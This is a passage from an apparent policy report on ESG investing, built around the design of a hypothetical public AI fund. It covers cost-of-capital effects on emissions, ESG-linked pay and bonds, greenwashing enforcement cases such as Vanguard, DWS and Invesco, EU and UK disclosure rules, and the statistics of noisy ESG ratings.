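A company's impact counts as worse when it emits more per dollar of sales, so a negative elasticity means that the company gets dirtier when its capital gets more expensive.

There is a simple reason why this could happen. Cleaner production usually needs new equipment, which costs a lot now and pays back slowly, and a high cost of capital makes slow payments worth less. If a project pays C next year and the payment then grows at a rate g for ever, its value at a cost of capital r is:

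value = C / (r − g)

Suppose a cement maker can keep its old kiln, which brings in a steady $7 million a year, or switch to a cleaner one, which brings in $4 million in the first year and 3% more each year after that. At a 7% cost of capital, the old kiln is worth 7 / 0.07 = $100 million and the new one is worth 4 / (0.07 − 0.03) = $100 million. If investors shun the company and its cost of capital rises to 8%, the old kiln is worth $87.5 million and the new one only $80 million, so the company keeps the old one.

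The data fit this explanation. Among the dirtiest fifth of companies, a 10% rise in the share price was followed by a drop in emissions of about 8 tonnes per million dollars of revenue over the next year. Clean companies showed no clear response. A share price might rise because investors expect a company to clean up, but a test using the returns of other companies in its industry gave a similar result. Tests that tried to isolate the cost of capital were also consistent with the explanation.

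The effect is modest relative to what these companies emit. Powell (2026), in *Does ESG divestment cut emissions?*, reports figures from the revised version of the paper, Hartzmark and Shue (2026). A rise of one percentage point in the cost of capital goes with 6.2 more tonnes of emissions per million dollars of sales, about half a per cent of the 1,309 tonnes that the typical dirty firm in the paper's calculations emits.

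Emissions per dollar also depend on prices, as with the oil company in the last section. But Hartzmark and Shue found that the changes persisted and grew over longer periods, so prices are less likely to be the whole explanation. They also accept that a company's total emissions fall if capital becomes expensive enough to make it shrink.

A stronger objection is that the study covers changes in the cost of capital from all causes, while green investors offer cheaper capital on the condition that a company cleans up, which gives it a reason to do so. Hartzmark and Shue agree that this could work in theory but found little sign of it in practice. Sustainable funds mostly rewarded large percentage cuts in emissions, and they rewarded clean companies more than dirty ones for the same percentage cut. They even put a smaller share of their money into the cleanest companies in dirty industries than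 the market as a whole did.

### Leaving the industry or picking the best of it

Avoiding cement companies and buying shares in the cleanest one can have opposite effects on emissions. The 2026 version illustrates this with a clean firm and a dirty firm that each sell $35 billion a year and whose costs of capital differ by one percentage point. According to Powell, total emissions rise by 83,720 tonnes if investors move money between industries, and fall by 18,326 tonnes if they favour the cleaner firm within an industry.

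The difference comes from whether customers can switch. If only one cement maker has to raise its prices, builders buy from another, but if all of them do, builders still need cement, so output hardly falls and the dirtier production remains.

Both changes are small, though, at roughly 0.2% and 0.04% of the about 46 million tonnes the two firms emit together. They also depend on assumptions about how far output falls, and the researchers present them as rough calculations, so the direction of the result is more useful than its size.

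Green investors may not affect the cost of capital much in the first place. Powell also reports on a 2025 paper by Berk and van Binsbergen, whose model puts the effect of divestment at 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point. Clean and dirty shares are close substitutes, and investors who refuse to hold the dirty ones control only about 2% of wealth, so others buy what they sell at almost the same price. Applying Hartzmark and Shue's estimate to a 0.44 basis point increase, a dirty firm's emissions would rise by about 0.03 tonnes per million dollars of sales. If the model is right, divestment has very little effect, good or bad.

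That reassurance would not apply to a very large AI fund. In the same model, 84% of investors would have to hold only clean shares before the effect reached one percentage point. A fund that owned most of an economy's capital could come close to that by itself, with few other buyers left to offset its choices. If its S rewarded percentage cuts, it might withhold capital from cement makers, give large amounts to insurers, and record the result as progress.

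Such a fund could also tell the cement maker to replace the kiln. Berk and van Binsbergen, like Hartzmark and Shue, think investors would achieve more by using their rights as owners. Some evidence comes from a 2026 study, described by Powell, in which Lowry, Wang and Wei compared ESG funds with similar holdings. In some, the manager stood to earn more in fees if the companies did well. These funds did more research on environmental and social issues and were less likely to sell on bad news. After a shock to fund flows in 2016, on-site emissions fell at companies these funds favoured but didn't change significantly at companies favoured by other ESG funds.

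### Are investors backing promises or progress?

Dennis Bams and Bram van der Kroft have drawn nearly opposite conclusions in two versions of one paper, *Tilting the Wrong Firms*. Both versions split the data behind ESG ratings into what companies promise and what they have achieved, and both find that ratings mainly reflect the promises. In the 2026 version, companies with policies and targets on carbon emissions score 0.15 to 0.76 points higher out of 10, depending on the rater. Their actual emissions make no significant difference to the score at three of the four raters and a trivial difference at S&P.

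Both versions also report the same behavior among institutional investors that had signed the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI). In the 2026 version, these investors hold about 4.5% more of a company when its score for promises rises by one standard deviation, and they don't react to its score for performance.

The versions differ on what happens next. The December 2022 draft of *Tilting the Wrong Firms* found that companies hadn't kept their promises even up to 15 years later, and described the ratings as inflated. A portfolio of the best-rated 10% of companies in each industry had 40% higher emissions than the market and 217% more controversies. On this reading, investors were rewarding companies for writing reports rather than for improving their conduct.

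The 2026 version finds that promises do predict later improvement, and describes the same investors as backing companies "in transition". When PRI signatories owned one standard deviation more of such a company, its cost of equity was 0.27 percentage points lower afterwards. The company also obtained 15.6% more patents overall and 7.1% more for technology that limits climate change. Patents cost money, so they are better evidence of effort than a new policy.

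These findings are associations, as the researchers acknowledge for the cost of capital. Investors may have been good at spotting companies that were about to innovate. The researchers argue that greenwashers would make promises before the investors arrive, but these companies raised their ambitions afterwards. However, a company might write new policies to keep the investors it has just gained.

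The definition of a transition is very broad too. It covers every company whose performance is in the middle 60% of its industry, plus those at the bottom that make at least some promises. These companies make up 74% of the sample, so an investor choosing at random would mostly pick "transitioning" companies. Only 6% of companies count as dirty and not trying, which makes it hard to show that money affects them differently.

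The later version uses more than twice as much data (67,258 company-years instead of 31,832), and the researchers checked its performance scores against official records of toxic releases and fines. These are reasons to prefer it, but because the result reversed between drafts, other researchers still need to confirm it.

A simple start would be to run the 2026 method on the 2022 sample. This would show whether the reversal came from new data or from new choices in the analysis. Bams and van der Kroft have published their scores, which should make this easier.

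A better test would pair companies with the same past record, where only one made a promise, and track their measured emissions or injuries for ten years. If the companies that made promises improve more, the promises meant something. Testing whether investors' money helped would require companies that attracted it by accident, and Refinitiv's change of coverage provides some. Choi and colleagues examined these companies' toxic releases, greenhouse gas emissions and legal violations, and found no sign that their conduct had changed. But their main comparison ends in 2016, too early to capture most new factories.

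On present evidence, the claim that investors' money makes companies cleaner is plausible for some companies over long periods, but unproven.

### Social targets in executives' pay

A bonus with a social target is a small version of R + wS. A board might set its chief executive's bonus like this:

bonus = 90% × financial result + 10% × ESG result

The 10% plays the part of w. Unlike a share price, the contract tells the executive exactly what the social result is worth.

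*The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, a 2022 paper by the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, criticised tying executives' pay to ESG measures. About half of the S&P 100 companies they examined used some ESG measure in the chief executive's pay. The measures usually covered only a few of the ways a company affects people, which could draw effort away from the rest. Most companies also disclosed too little for an outsider to judge whether the executive had earned the money.

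In their 2024 paper *ESG Overperformance?*, Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett found that 63% of S&P 500 companies had an ESG component in executive pay. Among the companies that disclosed how their executives performed, about 2% reported missing their ESG targets, while about 22% missed their financial ones. Meeting the ESG targets wasn't associated with better ESG scores afterwards.

A bonus for meeting a target that executives almost never miss is close to a salary. If $200,000 of a bonus depends on ESG and the executive gets it 98% of the time, the expected payment is $196,000, and trying harder can add at most $4,000 to it.

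There are more innocent explanations for a low miss rate. Executives have more control over safety training than over profits, and a recession can put a reasonable profit target out of reach. Companies may also be more willing to disclose good results. And ESG scores are a poor test of whether conduct improved, for the reasons given in earlier sections. It would help if companies published each target next to the previous year's figure. For example, if last year's figure was 1.8 injuries per hundred workers, a target of fewer than 2.0 would allow the injury rate to rise.

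Other researchers found better results. Flammer, Hong and Minor reported in 2019 that large US companies that added social criteria to executive pay later reduced emissions and produced more green innovations. Cohen, Kadach, Ormazabal and Reichelstein studied companies in many countries and found in 2023 that important ESG outcomes also improved after companies adopted such pay, though financial performance did not.

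These studies contradict the claim that ESG pay never accompanies real change. They don't fully answer Bebchuk and Tallarita's criticism, because boards choose when to adopt a target. A board that has already approved a cleaner plant can promise its chief executive a bonus for lower emissions, even though emissions would have fallen without the bonus.

### Social targets in bonds and loans

A sustainability-linked bond ties a company's interest payments to a target. The company can spend the money on anything, but if it hasn't met the target by a set date, it pays a higher rate from then on. A common increase is 0.25 percentage points.

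Suppose a company issues an eight-year bond for €500 million, with a target due at the end of year five. If it misses the target, it pays a penalty of 0.25% of €500 million, or €1.25 million, in each of the remaining three years, for a total of €3.75 million. But if investors like the label enough to accept a rate 0.1 percentage points lower from the start, the company saves €0.5 million a year, or €4 million over eight years. It would then come out €0.25 million ahead even if it missed the target.

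In *Who Pays for Sustainability?*, Julian Kölbel and Adrien-Paul Lambillon found this pattern in real bonds. They estimated that issuers saved more, on average, than the highest penalty they could face, and called the difference a possible "free lunch".

Issuers can shrink the penalty further by setting a late target date, which leaves fewer years in which to pay it. Many bonds also contain a call option, which lets the company repay early. If the company in the example can repay at the end of year five, it may avoid the higher rate altogether, though it then has to borrow again at the market rate. A 2022 World Bank paper by Imtiaz Ul Haq and Djeneba Doumbia identified both features as loopholes.

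Missing a target does cost some firms money. Enel, an Italian power company and one of the largest issuers of these bonds, promised to emit no more than 148 grams of greenhouse gases per kilowatt-hour in 2023. It emitted 160 and had to pay the higher interest rate. Enel had set the target years in advance as a physical quantity, so there was little room to argue about whether it had missed.

Sustainability-linked loans are harder to check, because a bank and a borrower can agree on the terms in private. Meeting or missing the targets often changes the interest rate by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. In *ESG Lending*, Kim, Kumar, Lee and Oh found that many borrowers revealed little about their targets, and that these borrowers' ESG scores tended to get worse after they took out the loan.

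The money at stake in most of these contracts is small compared with the cost of changing how a company operates. No company will build a €100 million furnace just to avoid a €3.75 million penalty. A larger penalty might be enough, but it would also give the company more reason to negotiate an easy target at the start.

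## What have the greenwashing cases against funds established?

A regulator that suspects a fund of breaking its promises can demand internal emails that researchers would not see. The resulting cases give some of the best evidence of what managers of ESG-labelled funds did, though some cases are more reliable than others. In Australia, a judge weighed the evidence against Vanguard and explained his reasons at length. American managers usually settle without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court tests the regulator's account.

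### A bond fund that skipped three-quarters of its bonds

Vanguard's Australian arm launched the Ethically Conscious Global Aggregate Bond Index Fund in August 2018. The fund tracked an index that Bloomberg had designed at Vanguard's request, and MSCI did the ethical screening. In a media release, a YouTube interview and a talk to fund managers, Vanguard gave the impression that all the bonds had passed a check against ESG criteria. On its website and in its product disclosure statements (the legal documents for investors), Vanguard claimed this only for bonds issued by companies.

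Both claims were wrong, as O'Bryan (2024) set out in his Federal Court judgment, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Vanguard Investments Australia Ltd (No 2)*. In February 2021, about 74% of the fund by market value had gone through no research or screening. The screen didn't apply to government treasuries, and it missed 81.6% of securitised bonds, which are backed by bundles of loans such as mortgages.

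The narrower claim was much closer to the truth, because only 6.4% of company bonds by value had not been screened. MSCI generally researched only listed companies. Where several companies shared a stock exchange ticker, it researched the one with the most debt and applied the result to the others. From July 2020 the fossil fuel screen also did not cover companies that transported thermal coal or explored for it. The fund held at least 23 bonds from 12 issuers that broke its rules on matters such as fossil fuels and alcohol.

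Vanguard had heard about the problem before it published the media release. In August 2018, an industry body that certifies responsible funds told Vanguard that the screen covered only 15% to 16% of the fund and that the fund's documents didn't describe this accurately. A Vanguard analyst replied that the screen covered 48%, because government debt made up the other 52% of the benchmark. A week later, Vanguard published the media release with its claim about all the bonds. Based on the 2021 figures, the screen covered about 26%.

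O'Bryan found that Vanguard had been reckless in the media release, the interview and the talk. The senior manager who gave the interview and the talk knew the screen's limits, and O'Bryan inferred that she had helped to prepare the release. He didn't find the disclosure statements reckless. The staff who understood the index worked in a different team from those who looked after the documents, and Vanguard had no reliable way of passing that knowledge between the teams. Both sides agreed that Vanguard hadn't meant to break the law.

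When Vanguard's head of risk learned of the errors in February 2021, the company halted trading in the fund's exchange-traded units and reported itself to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). ASIC later asked the court for a penalty of A$21.6 million, and Vanguard proposed between A$9 million and A$11.25 million. In September 2024 O'Bryan set the penalty at A$12.9 million, after taking 25% off A$17.2 million for Vanguard's cooperation. ASIC (2024) called it the highest penalty yet for greenwashing.

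ASIC alleged that investors had lost the chance to invest according to their values, not that they had lost money. Vanguard replied that withdrawals hadn't noticeably risen after it disclosed the errors, which suggested that the screen hadn't mattered much to investors. O'Bryan rejected this because the decision to sell also depends on taxes and the fund's performance. He was right that the withdrawal data can't settle the question, but they don't rule out Vanguard's interpretation.

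### DWS and the policy on its website

DWS, Deutsche Bank's fund management arm, told clients that ESG was in its "DNA". From 2019 its American website also carried a policy that required its analysts to consider important ESG issues in their valuation models, research reports and recommendations.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises investment managers, found that DWS's American subsidiary had failed to carry out parts of that policy from August 2018 until late 2021. The subsidiary settled for $19 million, according to the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023). The other $6 million of the $25 million was for unrelated failures in its anti-money-laundering controls.

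The evidence included DWS's internal reviews, which showed that analysts' documented compliance with the policy was inconsistent. However, *SEC Continues to Focus on ESG*, a note for investment advisers from the law firm Stradley Ronon, points out that the SEC didn't allege that the skipped research had significantly changed any investment decision or that clients had been harmed. Stradley Ronon treats such violations as technical. That seems too lenient, since a client who has chosen a manager for its research process should get that process whether or not it changes the portfolio. But the order gives no reason to think that the portfolios would have been different if the analysts had followed the policy.

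The SEC also didn't confirm the accusation that made the case famous. Sustainable Investor's *DWS Handed Greenwashing Fine* reports that Desiree Fixler, DWS's former head of ESG, accused the firm of making misleading statements in its 2020 annual report about the size of its ESG assets. The SEC order covers the American subsidiary and, as DWS noted, alleges no material misstatements in its financial disclosures or its funds' prospectuses. This doesn't prove that Fixler was wrong about the parent company.

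In Germany, police raided DWS and Deutsche Bank in 2022, and the chief executive of DWS resigned. Prosecutors said at the time that ESG factors had played a part in only a minority of investments, contrary to the funds' sales prospectuses. They ended the case in April 2025 with a €25 million fine. IPE reports that they fined DWS because it had advertised itself as an ESG "leader" between mid-2020 and January 2023, while it was still changing how it worked. DWS accepted the fine and said that the prosecutors had found a "negligent administrative offence", which is much less serious than fraud.

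The German prosecutors said their case concerned the same behaviour as the American one, according to Claims Journal's *Deutsche Bank's DWS Pays $27M in German Greenwashing Case* (2025). DWS should therefore count only once in any tally of cases used to estimate how common greenwashing is.

### Invesco counts its index funds

From 2020 to 2022, the fund manager Invesco told clients that between 70% and 94% of its parent company's assets were "ESG integrated". The SEC (2024) found that those figures included many index funds that did not consider ESG.

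Nicholson reports in *SEC Charges Invesco Advisers for Misleading Statements About ESG Integration* that one of the funds was Invesco's largest exchange-traded fund, the QQQ Trust, which tracks the 100 largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. An index fund buys whatever is in its index, so its manager makes no investment decisions that could integrate ESG.

Index funds made up about a third of the assets in Invesco's figures, according to Simpson Thacher's *Adviser Settles ESG Greenwashing Violations (Registered Funds Regulatory Update)* (2025). Suppose a manager with $1,000 billion says that $900 billion, or 90%, is ESG integrated. If a third of that $900 billion is in ordinary index funds, the correct figure is $600 billion, or 60%.

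Even the 60% would mean little without a definition of "ESG integration", and Invesco had no written policy that gave one. Under a loose enough definition, an analyst who glanced at an ESG rating before buying shares in an oil company would count as having integrated ESG.

Invesco had a strong commercial reason to report a high figure. In 2019 an internal analysis warned that clients with at least $370 billion might leave, and Invesco sped up its ESG work in response. It set a goal of 100% integration and kept it after senior staff in its index fund business objected to counting all their funds, according to Kramer Levin's *Advisory Firm Pays $17.5M Civil Penalty to Settle SEC Charges*. Invesco paid $17.5 million without admitting or denying the findings.

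Invesco's 100% goal is an example of Goodhart's law. Invesco could have raised the share by changing how it managed money, but that is slow and expensive, while reclassifying an index fund required little more than deciding what to count.

### Five more cases, and how the promises failed

Two SEC (2022) press releases describe earlier American cases, against BNY Mellon and Goldman Sachs Asset Management. Kramer Levin also summarises the case against WisdomTree, which involved three funds, according to BenefitsPRO's *SEC Fines Invesco Advisers $17.5M Over Misleading ESG Investing Claims* (2024). Aligiannis's *And the record greenwashing penalty goes to…* (2026) covers the Australian pension providers Mercer and Active Super.

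| Date | Manager | Authority | Promise | Failure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | BNY Mellon | SEC | Every investment in certain funds had passed an ESG quality review | Some had no review | $1.5 million |
| Nov 2022 | Goldman Sachs Asset Management | SEC | Staff would fill in an ESG questionnaire before choosing a company | Staff filled in many questionnaires afterwards | $4 million |
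| Aug 2024 | Mercer | Federal Court of Australia | "Sustainable Plus" options would avoid alcohol, gambling and carbon-intensive fuels | The options gave exposure to 49 such companies | A$11.3 million |
| Oct 2024 | WisdomTree | SEC | Three funds would avoid fossil fuel and tobacco companies | The funds held some | $4 million |
| Mar 2025 | Active Super | Federal Court of Australia | The fund had eliminated or restricted investments such as gambling, coal mining and Russian companies | The fund still held some | A$10.5 million |

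Mercer, Active Super and WisdomTree each promised to exclude certain companies but invested in some of them anyway. This is the easiest kind of failure for an outsider to detect, since it takes only a list of holdings and a list of what each company does.

Vanguard's main problem was missing data. In 2019 a potential investor asked why the fund held bonds that looked like fossil fuel investments. Bloomberg explained that MSCI didn't cover some issuers, usually private companies that publish little, and that the index rules let such issuers in, so missing data counted as a pass. In its own ratings, by contrast, MSCI marks a company down for missing injury data. An AI fund that treated missing data as Bloomberg's index did could follow its instructions exactly and still fill up with private companies for which it had no ESG data.

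BNY Mellon, Goldman and DWS had all described a research process that their staff didn't always follow. Goldman's was the most elaborate. According to Houlihan, Blizzard and colleagues in *SEC Continues Enforcement Scrutiny of ESG Claims by Investment Advisers*, its questionnaire produced numerical scores, which staff were supposed to weight by what mattered in each industry and consider when deciding how much of a company to hold. In effect, Goldman had built its own ESG rating. But some of the scores were produced after the purchase, so they can't have influenced the decision to buy. Staff often relied on earlier ESG research instead, so these investments may still have had some scrutiny.

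An AI manager could easily avoid this kind of failure by completing every questionnaire on time and filing it correctly. An auditor could check the dates but would still not know whether the answers had changed any purchases. To find out, the auditor could rerun some decisions with the ESG scores removed. If the manager then bought the same shares in the same amounts, the questionnaires had not affected those decisions. This test would be nearly impossible with human managers, who can't forget a score they have already seen. An AI manager could repeat a decision from the same starting point if its records were complete enough to recreate it.

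Invesco overstated the percentage of its firm-wide assets that were ESG-integrated, so no client could have discovered the false statement by looking through one fund. Finding it required a definition of ESG integration and a count of all the assets that met it.

### Keeping a promise and doing good

In each of these cases, the authority compared what the manager said with what it did. No authority had to decide whether the fund had made the world better off.

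Suppose one fund promises to hold no coal miners and keeps that promise by selling its only mining shares to a hedge fund. The mine digs as much coal as before. Another fund promises to hold no heavy emitters, but a fault in its screen leaves it with a large stake in a cement maker. It uses its votes to get the company to replace its kiln, and emissions fall. Only the second fund misled its investors and may have to pay a penalty, even though it helped reduce emissions and the first fund did not.

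The cases still served a purpose, because investors can't choose what their money supports if the labels are false. Many also want to avoid profiting from tobacco or gambling whether or not their choice affects those industries, and an accurate screen is what they are paying for. O'Bryan treated the lost chance to invest by one's values as a harm in its own right, which is reasonable even if a perfect screen would have changed nothing at the excluded companies.

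Authorities do examine effects when a company advertises them. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority upheld complaints against Eurowings and Qatar Airways over claims that passengers could offset up to 100% of the carbon emissions from their flights. The law firm RPC's *Green Claims Update* (2026) reports that the airlines couldn't show that the schemes would fully offset a given passenger's flight or had reduced its environmental impact.

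The same logic gives a cautious fund a reason to promise as little as possible about results, so enforcement can make claims more accurate but less useful. "We consider ESG factors" is hard to disprove if the fund keeps records. A lawyer would probably remove "Our investments will cut injuries by a tenth" because it could turn out to be plainly false.

A clean enforcement record would show only that the AI fund's manager had followed its mandate. If S were a poor measure of social good, an AI manager that maximised it and reported it honestly would still give no grounds for a case like these.

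### Whom do regulators pursue?

Cases against eight managers over about three years don't show how common greenwashing is among funds. As with accusations against companies, a case arises only if somebody notices a problem, and an authority must also decide to act. Vanguard reported itself, but a less honest manager with the same fund might have quietly corrected the documents and never been taken to court.

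Large penalties are the most visible of ASIC's interventions, but most ended without a court case. Aligiannis reports that from July 2022 to June 2024 the regulator obtained 60 corrections to firms' disclosures, issued 19 infringement notices and started three civil penalty cases. The notices totalled A$270,360, or about A$14,000 each. We can't tell from these figures how many funds ASIC examined and found to be accurate, so we can't use them to estimate how widespread the problem is.

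ASIC's stated priorities for 2026 don't mention greenwashing. Aligiannis expects less enforcement, partly because managers are probably removing ESG claims to avoid having to prove them. A fall in cases could mean that funds have become more honest, that they are making fewer ESG claims, or that ASIC is pursuing other issues. Checking a random sample of funds every year would help ASIC tell which explanation is right.

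### Are the penalties large enough?

The penalties are tiny compared with the assets these firms manage. Invesco Advisers managed about $746 billion in 2024, so its $17.5 million penalty comes to about 2.3 cents for every $1,000. Vanguard's penalty was proportionally larger, at a little over 1% of the A$1.1 billion in the fund.

The assets belong to clients, though, so they are a poor guide to whether a penalty deters. A manager who thought only about money would be put off if

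penalty × chance of being caught > gain from the false claim

Vanguard's A$12.9 million penalty was heavy relative to the fund's revenue, which was about A$1.03 million from 2018 to 2020. The fund lost money in each of those years. Even if Vanguard's misleading claims had produced all of that revenue, the expected penalty would exceed it as long as the chance of being caught was above 8%. The judge accepted that Vanguard had also gained in reputation, which is harder to measure in dollars.

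Invesco's penalty looks light. If its ESG claims kept 5% of the $370 billion it feared losing, and it earned a 0.2% annual fee on that money, it would have collected $37 million a year, about twice the penalty. Both percentages are guesses, and nobody has shown that the claims kept any clients. But with so much money at stake, even a small effect on clients would have made the claims profitable.

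The consequences for a firm can also go well beyond the fine. Police raided DWS, and the firm lost its chief executive. The Australian court ordered Vanguard to display a notice headed "Notification of Misconduct by Vanguard" on its website for a year, at its own expense.

An AI fund owned by the public would need a different deterrent, because a fine would take money from the same citizens the fund had misled. A fine would also influence the AI manager only by lowering R in its objective, so the manager would weigh honesty against return. Accuracy would work better as a condition the manager must meet before it can trade, with the people who supervise it held accountable for any failure.

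### The United States changes direction

The SEC had already dissolved its Climate and ESG Task Force when it brought the Invesco case in November 2024. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *SEC ESG Enforcement Is Still Alive*, took the case as a sign that enforcement would continue without the task force. Since 2025, however, federal policy has turned against ESG investing itself. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposal that would have required funds and advisers to disclose more about their ESG strategies.

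In August 2026 the Treasury proposed rules for Trump Accounts, tax-advantaged savings accounts for children. The rules would exclude any fund that tracks an ESG index or advertises an ESG focus, according to a Mondaq policy roundup. A pending Labor Department rule would replace a regulation that lets retirement plan managers use ESG factors to choose between otherwise comparable options. Also in August, 16 state attorneys general warned the four largest accounting firms that supporting climate disclosure frameworks might break state law.

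So an American fund manager now has reason to worry about having an ESG label, even an accurate one. A future SEC could still bring cases like the ones against DWS and Invesco without any new law, because those cases relied on the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which bans misleading clients about anything. The number of American cases is also a poor measure of conduct, since it depends so much on who runs the agency. The designers of a public AI fund should expect the same pressure on whoever checks its S.

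### What funds in Europe may claim

European rules specify more of what a claim must say in advance. Since 2021, the EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR) has required funds to explain their sustainability claims. Funds that promote environmental or social characteristics follow its Article 8, and funds with sustainable investment as their objective follow the stricter Article 9. The two articles were meant to govern disclosure, but fund managers soon began advertising "Article 8" and "Article 9" as if they were quality marks.

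In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to replace them with three actual categories, for sustainable funds, transition funds, and funds that take a more basic ESG approach. At least 70% of a fund's investments would have to follow its category's strategy, and each category would have its own list of excluded activities. Funds would have 18 months to prepare after the proposal becomes law, so the existing regulation still applies in late 2026.

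Under guidelines from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, a fund with a term such as "ESG" or "sustainable" in its name should use at least 80% of its investments to meet the environmental or social aims in its own strategy. Funds with environmental or sustainability terms in their names should also exclude companies that earn more than a set share of their revenue from fossil fuels. The guidelines have covered new funds since November 2024 and older ones since May 2025. Vanguard's fund, which promised screened bonds but screened only 26% of them, would fall far short of the 80% if the guidelines applied to it.

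But the 80% threshold can be less demanding than it sounds, because the fund writes the strategy that its investments must follow. If the strategy is to buy companies with above-average ESG ratings, a fund can reach 80% by relying on those ratings, despite their faults. The exclusions are firmer, since a company's revenue from coal doesn't depend on a rater's opinion of its policies.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority takes a more general approach. Under its anti-greenwashing rule, in force since 31 May 2024, sustainability claims by any firm it supervises must match the product and be fair, clear and not misleading, whatever the fund is called. The authority also offers voluntary labels. A fund that uses the "Sustainability Impact" label must aim for a measurable positive effect and report on its progress, so the rules address whether a fund does any good only if it chooses to use the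 label.

The EU's Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive took effect on 27 September 2026 and covers green claims made to consumers about almost any product. RPC lists what it bans outright:

- general terms such as "eco" or "sustainable" with nothing to back them up
- claims about carbon emissions that rely on offsetting
- legal minimum requirements presented as a special feature
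- sustainability labels that don't meet the directive's standards

The directive changes the EU's general consumer law, which also applies to financial services, but specific rules for funds take priority where the two conflict. Each member state sets its own penalties, and RPC says the highest could exceed 4% of annual turnover. In 2020, 4% of Vanguard Australia's income would have been A$11.9 million, slightly less than the penalty it received.

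### Claims about the future

A promise for 2050 is harder to check than a claim about last year's holdings. In October 2025 a Paris court ruled in a case that environmental groups had brought against TotalEnergies, the French oil and gas company. TotalEnergies had told consumers on its website that it aimed for carbon neutrality by 2050 and was a major player in the energy transition. The court held that these statements were misleading because the company was still expanding its oil and gas production, and ordered it to remove them.

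The court could compare TotalEnergies' promise with what the company was already doing, even though it couldn't know what the company would emit in 2050. Suppose a company emits 100 million tonnes of carbon a year in 2025 and promises to reach zero by 2050. If it cuts the same amount each year, it must cut 4 million tonnes a year and should be down to 60 million by 2035. If it has already approved oil fields that will keep its emissions at 100 million tonnes in 2035, it would have to make the whole cut in the last 15 years, at nearly 7 million tonnes a year. That isn't impossible, but a consumer who reads "carbon neutral by 2050" wouldn't guess that all the cuts would come after 2035.

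The new EU directive makes this kind of comparison easier. A company may advertise a future environmental result only if it has published a plan for achieving it, an independent expert has verified the plan, and the expert's findings are public. This is better than a bare promise, but an expert who can verify that a plan is detailed and affordable may not be able to tell whether the company's next chief executive will stick to it.

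Funds make similar promises, such as a portfolio with net-zero emissions by 2050, but unlike an oil company, a fund can keep its promise by selling its oil shares the day before the deadline. The plan would be credible, the expert could verify every step, and the fund would meet its target while the oil companies pumped as much as before. Detecting this would require the fund to report how much of the fall in its emissions came from companies it still owned and how much from companies it had sold.

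## What happens when a fund maximises a score that is noisy and can be influenced?

The AI fund's social score, S, can mislead its manager because raters make mistakes and because companies push their scores up. It is simplest to begin with the mistakes and assume for now that nobody tries to influence the score.

### Picking winners from a noisy list

Say that every company has a true level of ESG performance, which each rater sees with some error:

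score = true performance + error

If raters' errors are uncorrelated with each other and with true performance, two raters' scores correlate only because both reflect true performance. The average correlation of 0.54 between raters then means that true performance accounts for 54% of the variation in a rater's scores and error for 46%. A score's correlation with true performance is the square root of 0.54, or about 0.73.

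If a fund buys the tenth of companies with the highest scores, and scores follow a bell curve, those scores average 1.76 standard deviations above the mean. The companies' true performance averages only 1.29 standard deviations above the mean, which is 1.76 multiplied by the correlation between score and true performance. It is lower because luck as well as good performance helps companies reach the top.

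| Score the fund uses | Correlation between raters | Correlation with the truth | True performance of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect score | 1 | 1 | 1.76 |
| Overall ESG rating | 0.54 | 0.73 | 1.29 |
| Social part | 0.42 | 0.65 | 1.14 |
| Governance part | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

A fund that picked companies at random would get 0, so even the governance score is well worth using. Noise of this kind wastes some of the fund's effort but doesn't make the fund work against the citizens' interests. If raters now agree as little as they did in the European data from 2025, the overall rating would do about as well as the governance score does here.

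Noise also makes a fund give up more return for each point of real social performance. On the same assumptions, 54% of any lead is real, so a company that scores 2 points above average is about 1.08 points better. A manager with w = 0.5 gives up half a percentage point of annual return for each point of score, which is about 0.93 percentage points for each real point. Multiplying every company's distance from the average by 0.54 would restore the trade-off the legislature intended.

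### Are six raters six opinions?

Independent errors partly cancel, so a fund can do much better by averaging several raters. For n raters whose scores correlate at r:

correlation of the average with the truth = √(n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r))

Six raters at 0.54 give √(3.24 / 3.70), or about 0.94.

The errors probably aren't independent, though. Raters read the same sustainability reports, so a company that undercounts its injuries misleads all six. Where companies publish nothing, raters often fill the gap with estimates, and raters that use the same method will make the same mistake. Estimates are common even for carbon. *The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) reports that Trucost, a widely used data provider, had estimated 80% of its figures for emissions from companies' own operations and purchased energy, and about 95% of its figures for supply chains.

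A modest shared error can undo much of the benefit of averaging. Suppose, for example, that true performance accounts for 40% of the variation in scores, an error common to all raters for 14%, and each rater's own error for 46%. Two raters' scores then have a correlation of 0.54, because they share both the truth and the common error. The average of six raters has a correlation of 0.81 with the truth, compared with 0.94 if the raters' agreement reflected only true performance. Even a thousand raters would raise it only to 0.86. Nobody can work out the real split between truth and common error from the correlations between raters, because both raise those correlations in the same way.

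### Correcting for noise

Berg, Kölbel and colleagues (2022), in *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns*, found a way to correct for noise and to look for shared errors at the same time. They used seven raters' scores for 1,297 companies from 2015 to 2020 to study how ESG performance relates to share returns. Noise makes such a link look weaker than it is, because much of the difference between a high score and a low one is luck:

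measured effect = true effect × (variation in true performance / variation in scores)

To undo this, the researchers replaced each rater's score with the part that the other raters' scores could predict. If the raters' errors are independent, that part reflects only the true value.

After the correction, the median estimate was 2.1 times as large. The size of the change also reveals how noisy each rater is:

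noise share = 1 − (uncorrected effect / corrected effect)

For MSCI, the estimated effect on the next month's return doubled, so about half of the variation in its scores was noise. Across raters, the noise share ranged from 23.7% to 98.5%. It was highest for Truvalue Labs, whose algorithms score companies from large amounts of online information. The median increase in the estimated effect was a factor of 2.1, which implies a correlation of about 0.69 between a score and the true value, close to the 0.73 from the simple model.

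Both figures assume that the raters' errors are independent, which the researchers could partly test. If they are, it shouldn't matter which raters' scores are used for prediction. The researchers dropped raters until the rest gave consistent answers, and in the work on share returns Moody's failed this test nearly every time. They think the most likely reason is that its errors are correlated with other raters' errors. Moody's scores also had the highest average correlation with the other six, so an investor who judged raters by their agreement with one another would have trusted Moody's the most.

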